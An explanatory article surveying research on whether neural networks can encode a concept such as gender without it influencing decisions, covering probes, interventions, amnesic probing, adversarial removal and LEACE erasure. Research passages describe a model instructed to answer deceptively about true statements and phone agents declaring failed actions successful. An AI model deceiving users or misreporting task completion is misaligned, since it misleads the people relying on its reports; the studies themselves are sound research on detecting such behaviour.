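# Whether neural networks can keep a representation without letting it influence decisions

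## What it means to encode something without relying on it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. People choose the layout, but a training procedure sets the multipliers, known as weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good enough. The network also computes many intermediate numbers whose meaning nobody chose in advance. Researchers often find information in these numbers that seems to make no difference to the output.

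A network encodes a fact about its input when someone can work out the fact from the network's intermediate numbers. It relies on the fact when changing only the representation of that fact would change its output. The question here is whether people can deliberately leave information inside a network while keeping it from influencing some or all of the network's decisions. They might want to do this because information that is legitimate to use for one purpose is often illegitimate to use for another. A chatbot can only refuse harmful requests if it can recognise them, so deleting everything it encodes about harm would be a poor way to make it safe.

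### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. The list a layer produces for a given input to the network is that layer's activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The part of the network after a chosen layer is the readout, which turns that layer's activation into an output.

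The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and transformers pass information along in a particular way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, set out the arithmetic. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at a single position. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

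h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is what the attention block adds and M(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, so what layer 3 writes is still there at layer 30 unless a later block writes something that cancels or swamps it. We should therefore expect the stream to contain leftover information, which may have been used only by much earlier layers or never used at all.

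### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main ways of studying a representation, and much of the disagreement on this subject comes down to what each can establish.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains separately, on activations recorded from one layer of a network, to predict some property of the input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. If it does well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer. Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe may compute the property from other information in the activations. As a check, they can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how accurate it still is.

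Even when a probe recovers a property accurately, the network may not use that property. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task with about fifty candidate answers. In one version of the task, when the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The correct answer was encoded in the stream but did not determine the output. It may still have had some influence, but not enough to make the model answer correctly.

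An intervention tests for influence directly. The researcher changes an activation partway through the computation, lets the rest run as normal and compares the outputs. One kind of intervention, ablation, deletes part of the activation, for instance by subtracting its component along a chosen direction. Another, a swap, replaces one concept's part of the activation with the corresponding part from a different input. If the output changes, the readout was using something the researcher altered.

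Probes and swaps can give very different results on the same network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. They then looked inside it for the relation between two noun phrases, one from each sentence. Probes found that relation at nearly every location they tested, but swaps showed it affecting the answer as the hypothesis predicted at only a handful.

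### A network that adds three numbers

The same paper contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. Between input and output sits one layer of three units, a unit being a single number in an activation. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4 the layer looks like this:

| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value for 2, 3, 4 | Weight in the output |
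|---|---|---|---|
| First | First input plus second | 5 | 0 |
| Second | All three inputs added | 9 | 1 |
| Third | The third input | 4 | 0 |

The output is 0 × 5 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4 = 9.

A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two inputs without error, because the unit's value is that sum. The network doesn't use this sum, however, because the first unit enters the output with a weight of zero. Given the inputs 2, 3 and 4, a network that added in two steps, as a person would, would add 2 and 3 to make 5, then 5 and 4 to make 9. Setting only its first unit to 50 would change its output to 54. In this network, the same change leaves the output at 9, while setting the second unit to 50 makes the output 50. Someone who had only the probe might reasonably guess that this network also adds in two steps.

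The answer still depends on the sum of the first two inputs, since changing the 2 to a 3 makes the network output 10. The network does not use the copy of that sum in the first unit, but the second unit includes the same sum in its total. A researcher who tested only the first unit and concluded that the sum did not matter would be wrong.

A small change to the weights gives a purer case. If the first unit subtracts the second input from the first, it holds −1 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. Swapping the first two inputs changes the unit's value to 1, but the answer stays at 9. The hidden layer therefore encodes which of those two inputs is larger, even though this has no effect on the answer.

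So a network can certainly encode something without relying on it, and a few weights are enough to build an example. This is hard to achieve in a network that nobody designed by hand, for a concept the network might well use.

### Reliance in a linear readout

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more practical example. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but it should not base its score on it. The paper's test is whether the score stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

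An employer is unlikely to avoid the problem just by deleting names and pronouns before the model sees the résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models could infer an applicant's race from a college affiliation, such as membership of an alumni network at Morehouse College, where most students are Black, and that their decisions shifted accordingly. Some of this information will reach the model whatever the employer deletes, so it matters what the model does with it.

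For the simplest kind of readout there is an exact condition. Let z be the activation at the chosen layer, and let the score be

s(z) = w·z + b

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·z means multiplying each weight by the matching number in z and adding up the results. Let v be the concept direction for gender: the direction in which the activation moves when gender changes and everything else stays put. Changing gender by an amount δ moves the activation from z to z + δv. The score then changes by

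s(z + δv) − s(z) = δ(w·v).

The constant and the rest of the activation cancel, so a change of gender does not change the score exactly when w·v = 0, meaning that the weights are at right angles to the concept direction. This condition does not limit the size of v. The activations for men and women can be arbitrarily far apart, and a probe can distinguish them perfectly, while the score stays the same.

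In the linear case, the choice of reliance measure also makes little difference. Fel and colleagues consider seven measures, including the effects of deleting the concept's part of the activation, replacing it with another applicant's, and adding random noise along v. They prove that all seven are zero exactly when w·v is zero, provided the activations vary along v.

The condition depends on having the right direction, and a probe can find the wrong one. A probe is trained to separate the groups as cleanly as possible, and the direction that does this may differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (k + g, g), where k is an applicant's skill and g is gender, coded as 1 or −1. Changing g moves both numbers equally, so the concept direction is (1, 1). But the best probe for gender uses only the second number,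 because the first also varies with skill, so the probe's direction is (0, 1).

An engineer who wanted the score to disregard gender might set the weights at right angles to the probe, w = (1, 0). Two applicants with a skill of 5 have the activations (6, 1) and (4, −1), so they score 6 and 4. Their scores differ even though the readout gives no weight to the number that the probe reads, because the first number also carries gender. With w = (1, −1), at right angles to the concept direction, both applicants score 5, because the readout uses the second number to cancel the effect of gender on the first. Whether a readout gives weight to a number that carries gender therefore doesn't establish whether the score relies on gender.

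Most real readouts are not linear. In a language model, the layers after a middle layer include many nonlinear steps, so there is no single w to check against v. How strongly the output responds to the concept can then vary between inputs. For example, if a screener's score cannot fall below zero, a very weak applicant gets zero whatever their gender, while a stronger applicant's score may change with gender. The seven measures can also disagree when the readout is nonlinear. The condition w·v = 0 still shows clearly what success would look like, but outside the linear case someone has to establish it across the inputs that matter.

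### Dividing the question

Masking a representation means keeping it but preventing it from influencing a specified set of decisions. Whether that is possible depends a lot on the details of this definition, starting with what does the masking.

In the adding network, the concept doesn't affect the output because two output weights are zero. Training can aim for a similar result, for example by penalising a model whenever its output responds to the concept, as Fel and colleagues do. A user can also give the model an instruction. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes Anthropic telling its model Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying out an unrelated sentence. "Bridge" and "California" were among the concepts active inside the model as it copied. That instruction introduced a concept, whereas an employer who tells a screener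 to disregard gender wants a concept already present to stay out of one decision. An instruction also leaves the weights unchanged. If the whole readout were linear, no instruction could change w·v, so any instruction that works must act through the nonlinear parts, such as attention, where the text determines how much one position draws on another.

It also matters which decisions the mask should cover, since one representation may feed several. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) shows that pushing activations along an internal direction for a user's expertise, found outside any hiring task, changes whom language models would hire. But the same cues can change one output and barely affect another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills but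 different cues to gender and ethnicity, and gave them to five language models, mostly small or dated ones. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male version, by about 1 to 3%. The job recommendations for men tilted only slightly towards management.

Part of that salary gap came from differences between the descriptive phrases in the male and female versions. When those phrases were the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four playing a senior expert. Because this evidence comes only from outputs, it can show that a salary estimate relies on cues to gender, but not whether a model encodes gender when its output stays the same.

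A network can appear not to rely on a representation if it is tested on too narrow a range of inputs. Karvonen and Marks tested instructions not to discriminate that had worked well in earlier, simpler evaluations. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the instructions failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

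Finally, a mask may not survive further training. While a network's weights stay fixed, a linear readout's w is fixed too, so a zero stays zero. Training can change both w and v. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty for relying on one fixed direction for the background. The classifier came to encode the background along a different direction, where the penalty no longer applied.

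The published arguments express three views, though the researchers who hold them do not form organised camps. The first, which Geiger and colleagues and Fel and colleagues support, is that networks routinely encode information that their decisions do not use. The second is that only removing information reliably stops its influence. Karvonen and Marks come closest to this view when they contrast telling a model to disregard race and gender with removing the signal. The third is partly about terminology. As Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and usability*, some philosophers reserve "representation" for states that a system actually uses, so they would not call an unused state a representation. The views differ on five questions: whether any test can show that nothing in the network reads the information, which decisions a representation can be masked from, whether an instruction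 alone can make a model hold a concept without using it, whether training can stop a network from relying on information without removing it, and whether masked information regains its influence after further training.

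## The view that encoding and reliance separate routinely

The adding network encodes something its output does not use, but only because someone chose its weights to illustrate this. The first view makes the stronger claim that ordinary training routinely produces networks that encode information they do not use, even information they might well have used. Two kinds of experiment support this claim. In one, researchers train a network on a task in which some property cannot help, then check whether the network encodes the property anyway. In the other, they remove or replace a property that the network does encode and check whether the output changes.

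### Encoding a property that cannot help

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gave an early demonstration. Its networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Tense can matter in this task, since "she left" does not follow from "she will leave". The researchers therefore kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Because tense is the same throughout this smaller dataset, it cannot help a network choose an answer. They built two more datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

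They trained four networks on each restricted dataset, and the same four on equally large samples of the unrestricted data. Then they trained probes to recover the property from the networks' activations on new sentences. For one network, the tense probe was right 82.8% of the time when tense could not have helped in training and 82.9% when it could, against 50% for guessing. Across all four networks and all three properties, restricting the data never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

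Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. These are lists of numbers, one list per word, produced by earlier training on a large body of text, and they already distinguish "walked" from "walks". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random lists instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

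They also invented a fully controlled task. The networks classified pairs of letter strings by whether both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still identify the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this information, so spare capacity is probably part of the explanation.

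These experiments show that networks encode properties their task doesn't require, but they don't quite show that the output is independent of those properties. Testing that takes an intervention. Training only on past-tense sentences doesn't push a network either to use tense or to ignore it, so its answers might well change on present-tense sentences.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed one. They asked which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words, and tested each by removing it:

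1. Record BERT's activations for many words and train a linear probe to predict the property from them.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction. If the probe's weights are w and the activation is h, the new activation is h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w. With w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), for example, h′ is (0, 4). Since w·h′ is always zero, this probe can no longer tell any two words apart.
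3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, remove what it finds, and repeat until a new probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the commonest value.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations and compare its accuracy with the original.
5. Start again from the original activations, remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, and compare.

The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection. Each round removes as many directions as the property has values, so removing a property with many values can delete a large part of the activation, which contains 768 numbers in BERT. The random control measures the damage from deleting that many directions, regardless of which ones.

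At BERT's last layer, where it normally predicted about 94% of words correctly, Elazar and colleagues found the following:

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
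| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The first two rows support this view. A probe could detect where phrases began and ended, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy. Part of speech was also easy to decode, but removing it greatly reduced accuracy. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what BERT used. Across the six properties, its rank correlation with importance was 0.085, although six is a very small sample.

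Several details favor a narrow reading of the phrase-boundary result. In this version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting, so the task came close to copying. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's own training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and 56.2% without phrase ends. These losses were small, but larger than those from removing random directions, which left accuracy at 57.5% and 57.3% respectively. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers also reduced accuracy more than removing them from most other layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries early on, so that the last layer contains only leftover information about them.

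The removal method also has faults. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more precise alternative, reports that twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360 dimensions, yet part of speech could still be decoded better than by guessing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for the last three properties in the table. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the method gave no evidence that BERT relied on either property. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction for each value of the property. For the 12 parts of speech, it lowered word accuracy by 7 points, compared with 21 for iterative projection, and random removal now did almost nothing. BERT does rely on part of speech, but apparently much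 less than the original figures suggest.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary test because the data were unavailable. The fault they found, that the method deletes too much, should matter little there, because it would exaggerate a network's reliance on a property, and the test found no reliance. A more serious worry is that the method deletes only what a linear probe can read, and BERT might use phrase boundaries in some other form.

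### Counting objects, solving puzzles and judging truth

More recent experiments have found similar mismatches in other kinds of network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the shapes in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a residual stream for each patch, plus one for an extra "class token", from which it produces its answer.

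Huang and Chang took a square's activation from an image that also contained a rectangle and copied it into the network as it processed an image containing only the square. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from 1 to 2. Since the square was in both images, the activation evidently carried something about the total, but probes on object patches in those layers recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object patches more than 90% of the time, but copying the patches' activations had no effect on the answer.

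Probes could also read the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. The researchers tentatively suggest that attention keeps moving information from the patches into the class token until late in the computation. Replacing the token in the middle layers would then have little effect, because later layers would restore the original count. Once attention has finished, information left in the patches can no longer affect the answer.

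This is about as clear an example of unused information as a trained network offers, because the network's architecture prevents the patches from having any influence after the last attention step. The evidence comes from one model and 20 pairs of images. The example also shows that probes can err in both directions, since someone relying on them would have dismissed the middle-layer patches, which did affect the count.

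Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by revising two internal states many times before it answers. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row, column or box, and with up to 96% accuracy whether the network's path through a maze led from start to goal. Yet deleting the directions these probes had found did about as little harm as deleting random ones. The network clearly relied on the states themselves, since deleting one of them throughout the computation lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19 points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points.

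This experiment doesn't establish that the Sudoku solver makes no use of information about broken rules, which would be surprising. Subtracting the component along one probe's direction is only the first round of the procedure that Elazar and colleagues used. They repeated it because a new probe can often find the same property again. The network may also hold a second copy of the information and use that one. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread widely across the state. When they divided the activations into a much larger set of components and deleted the 50 most active, Sudoku accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when they deleted 50 at random.

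In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and studied a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They broke the model's activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions, most of which are inactive for any given input. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

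Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and deleting 16 random features changed 1%. But deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model relied on the direction the probe found.

The mismatch is therefore between the probe's weights and the parts of the activation that affect the answer. A feature can align closely with a probe but be inactive nearly all the time, and while inactive it contributes nothing to the probe's total or to the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features based partly on how active they were, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's weights alone don't reveal what a model uses, but it isn't an example of a network encoding truth without using it.

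### When the task needed the information

Removing phrase-boundary information from BERT's last layer barely affected its performance, and the counting network no longer needed its object patches. In both cases, leaving the information unused did little or no harm. In other experiments, a network gives the wrong answer even though its activations encode the information needed for the right one, as in the earlier example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Evidence of this kind of failure has different implications for masking.

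The most detailed case concerns software agents that operate phones and websites. Some of these agents use a fast decision model for small choices, such as whether to continue or stop. The decision model receives the agent's record of its actions and a description of the current screen. These can conflict because an action may fail without the agent detecting it. For instance, an agent may tap a Wi-Fi switch and record success while the screen still shows the switch as off.

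Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, built 6,175 test cases that varied the record and the screen separately, covering phones, online shopping and simulated household tasks. When a step had failed but the record described it as a success, the four main decision models still stopped, bought the item or moved on in 53% to 100% of cases. One of them, decider-4b, was about 5% more likely to declare a phone task complete when the screen showed that the action had worked, and about three times as likely when the record merely listed the action.

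For the three of the four models with public weights, linear probes on the activations did much better than the models' own output scores. The researchers measured both by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In phone cases where the record always reported success and only the screen showed what had actually happened, the output scores reached 0.51 to 0.61 and the probes 0.74 to 0.79. The probes scored 1.00 on the shopping and household tasks, but so did a classifier that saw only the input text, because failures there left obvious traces such as "Nothing happens." Only the phone result is therefore evidence about the models' internal processing.

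Swapping activations layer by layer gave some idea of how this happens. By layer 24 of 32 in decider-4b, 60% of the screen's effect on phone decisions was present at the point where the model reads off its answer, compared with only 25% of the effect of the false claim of success. That second figure rose to 62% by layer 30. So the information about failure arrived first, and the false claim's influence then outweighed it.

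Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, report something similar in models that read images. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from pictures of individual cards, each listing an item's attributes, such as cost and weight. But when it had to choose three compatible items within a budget from a grid of eight cards, only 19.75% of its answers were valid. In four smaller models with the same difficulty, probes could tell which items belonged to the solution with an AUROC of about 0.7. This evidence is limited because reading one card and choosing among eight are separate computations, and an AUROC of 0.7 is well short of identifying the solution reliably. Dai and colleagues explicitly say the probes do not show that the models had solved the task internally.

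A probe may also disagree with the model's answer because it has picked up some feature of the question's wording. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which examines yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, guards against this by pairing each question with a near-identical one that reverses the causal direction. It counts the direction as encoded only if the probe's answer also reverses and control probes stay at chance.

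Even when the gap is real, a wrong answer does not prove that the information had no effect on the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. A model scores two options and picks the one with the higher score. The first always scores 0, and the second scores −2 or −1 depending on some hidden fact. The model always picks the first option, but anyone who can see the scores can work out the fact. If the fact were an applicant's gender, a résumé screener like this would make the same yes-or-no decision for men and women, but a recruiter who ranked applicants by the second score would be treating them differently.

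### Finding non-use and causing it

Together these experiments make it hard to maintain that any information a probe can read must influence the output. But they aren't enough for someone who wants to mask a concept, because the concept has usually been chosen in advance and is often useful for the network's task. In almost all of these experiments, researchers searched a finished network for information that happened not to affect the output. In none of them did researchers make a network stop relying on a concept while leaving the information in place.

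Ravichander and colleagues came closest, because they chose their properties beforehand. But they made each property useless for the task, which is rarely possible. If past hiring decisions favoured men, a model trained to imitate them will do better by using gender. An employer could try to balance the data so that gender predicts nothing, but as the tense experiment illustrates, a network may still respond to a property that doesn't help with its task.

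Failures to use information are even less help, because nobody chose them and further training tends to repair them. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. The task was to choose between verb forms, as in "The keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total, a probe on the final activation of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could detect almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still no better than chance.

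The reason is that the condition under which a linear readout ignores a direction, w·v = 0, arose by accident. The model prefers "are" to "is" when h·(w_are − w_is) is positive, where h is the final activation and w_are and w_is are the output weights for each word. Early in training, the difference between those weights did not yet point along the direction in which singular and plural subjects differed, so the model encoded the subject's number but the readout did not use it. The two directions aligned as training continued. In much smaller models, He and colleagues found that raising the learning rate of the output weights alone closed a similar gap between encoding and use sooner, though they trained only one model at each setting.

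Deliberate training can have the same effect. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained decider-4b on phone examples labelled by whether the action had really worked. On unfamiliar apps, when an action failed but was reported as successful, the trained model wrongly declared success 47% of the time, down from 91%. Its decisions now depended heavily on the screen and very little on the claim of success. Training only on phone examples did not help with shopping or household tasks, but the model began to use the information where training rewarded it for doing so. Training on biased hiring decisions similarly rewards a model for using gender, which works against any attempt to mask gender.

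The counting network suggests one way people could stop a network from using a representation. An engineer can design a network in which some positions have no route to the output, so information held only there would not influence the output. In the counting network, however, the class token also encoded the count, and the answer comes from that token. Cutting off one copy of a concept achieves little unless the engineer can also deal with the others.

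## The view that only removing information stops its influence

Nearly all the evidence for the first view concerns one readout at one point in training. The condition w·v = 0 relates an activation to a single set of weights. A company whose résumé screener ignores gender would therefore have to check again if it retrained the screener or fed the same activations to a new program that estimates salaries. The main attraction of erasure is that it would make these checks unnecessary, because no program could recover gender from activations that carried no information about it.

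### The argument from information

Let C be a concept, z an activation and s an output computed from z alone. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(C; s) ≤ I(C; z)

The layers after z can rearrange or discard information about the concept, but they cannot create any. If the mutual information I(C; z) is zero, the output is independent of the concept however complicated those layers are. *LEACE* uses the data processing inequality to justify erasing concepts from networks without inspecting their weights.

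The inequality applies only if the output depends on nothing but z. In a transformer, deleting gender information from one token's residual stream leaves it in the streams of other tokens, and attention can copy it back.

An activation can also be statistically independent of gender and still let gender influence decisions. Suppose half the male applicants and half the female applicants studied science, and the rest studied arts. A screener's activation is 1 for male scientists and female arts graduates, and 0 for everyone else. Half the men and half the women get a 1, so nobody can infer an applicant's gender from the number alone. Yet a screener that hires everyone with a 1 rejects a female scientist it would have hired if she were a man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an abstract version of this case to show that anyone who knows the other fact, here the applicant's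 subject, can work out the hidden attribute from such a number.

The argument is conclusive only if the activation stays the same when the concept changes and everything else about the applicant is held fixed. The readout then receives identical numbers and must give an identical output. Erasure methods aim for a weaker condition, usually a statistical one on a whole population, and even that has been hard to achieve.

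### Training against a detector

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, assumed that a decision cannot depend on an attribute that cannot be predicted from the representation behind it. They had credit, insurance and hiring decisions in mind, but found no suitable public data, so they used tweets. Their networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They tried to remove the writer's gender, age and race from the representations, using dialect as a proxy for race. Each attribute was evenly balanced in the data, so guessing it would be right 50% of the time.

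They used adversarial training, which involves three networks. An encoder turns the tweet into a vector, a classifier uses the vector for the main task, and an adversary tries to predict the attribute from the same vector. The adversary learns to reduce its own errors, while the encoder learns to reduce the classifier's errors and increase the adversary's. In the basic version, the encoder minimises

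L(task) − L(adversary)

where L is a measure of error. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute from its vectors. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and saw the same data.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
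|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The gap probably arises because the encoder only has to fool the adversary it currently faces, while the attacker can be trained on the finished vectors. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped only in some settings. Using five adversaries at once cut the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score cannot be trusted to show that the information is gone.

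This is good evidence that removal is difficult and easy to misjudge. It is much weaker evidence that the leftover information influenced anything, because the experiment measured only what an attacker could recover.

### Making the averages equal

Later researchers wanted a guarantee that did not depend on one particular detector failing. Iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, keeps deleting directions until a newly trained probe fails. Belrose and colleagues replaced this search with an exact condition and a method that satisfies it, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

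They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation:

E[z | C = c] = E[z] for every value c of the concept.

The proof relies on the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation. If all groups share one average activation, they therefore also share one average score. The usual measures of error are convex, so varying the scores around their average cannot reduce the expected error, and the classifier does no better than one that gives every example the same score. Conversely, if the average activations differ, a classifier can beat a constant guess by shifting its scores slightly in the direction of the difference.

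Masking needs one set of weights to be at right angles to a concept direction, whereas making the groups' averages equal ensures that every set of weights gives the groups the same average score. However, the original difference between the averages differs slightly from the concept direction because it also includes anything that tends to accompany the concept.

There are many ways to make averages equal, including replacing every activation with zero. LEACE makes the smallest possible change, measured by average squared distance, among methods that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant:

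1. Subtract the average activation, then rescale and rotate the data so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
2. Find the part of each whitened activation that lies along the directions correlated with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening for that part and subtract it from the original activation.

In symbols, r(z) = z − A⁺PA(z − μ), where μ is the average activation, A whitens, P picks out the correlated part, and A⁺ reverses the whitening.

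An example with two numbers shows why the whitening matters. Suppose each number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and men and women differ on average only in the first. Deleting the first number turns (2, 1) into (0, 1), and the average squared change across the data is 1. LEACE instead replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second, which is 0.8 times the second. This turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1), and the average squared change is only 0.36. The groups' averages are now equal, but LEACE has kept the part of the first number that could be predicted from the second.

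Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. A linear classifier could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the profession classifier's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations. After erasure, a linear classifier gives men and women equal average scores across the whole set of biographies, but it can still treat them differently within a profession.

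### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose an activation is a single number, equal to −1 or 1 for women and −3 or 3 for men, with each value equally likely within its group. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained on the number learns only a constant guess. Squaring the number gives 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, which separates the groups perfectly. Even a linear rule can extract some information if someone chooses its threshold by hand, since calling everyone above 2 a man is right 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it limits only the expected error that training minimises.

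In practice, linear erasure can leave a lot of information that nonlinear networks can recover. He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models' activations on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit the eraser, linear probes for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, but small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a language model's later layers, which are also nonlinear, can no longer recover a concept. Fel and colleagues found a similar gap with a quadratic reader after using LEACE in training.

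Later layers can also rebuild a concept after it is removed from one layer, using what remains in that layer or information from other positions in the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations, pass the erased activations to the next layer, and repeat the process through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the original network would not work, because each erasure changes later layers' activations.

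They scrubbed parts of speech from several language models and measured how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. A LLaMA model with 7 billion weights went from 0.69 to 1.73, but stayed at 0.69 when random directions were deleted instead. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, went from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by guessing tokens from their frequency alone. This is a severe test because language models need grammatical information nearly everywhere, but it shows how much thorough removal can damage a model.

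Newer methods also try to prevent nonlinear models from recovering the information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that attributes remained partly recoverable after earlier nonlinear methods. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that captures nonlinear relationships, while preserving information useful for the main task. It removed more of the attributes than earlier methods did, but there was still a trade-off between removing them and preserving useful information.

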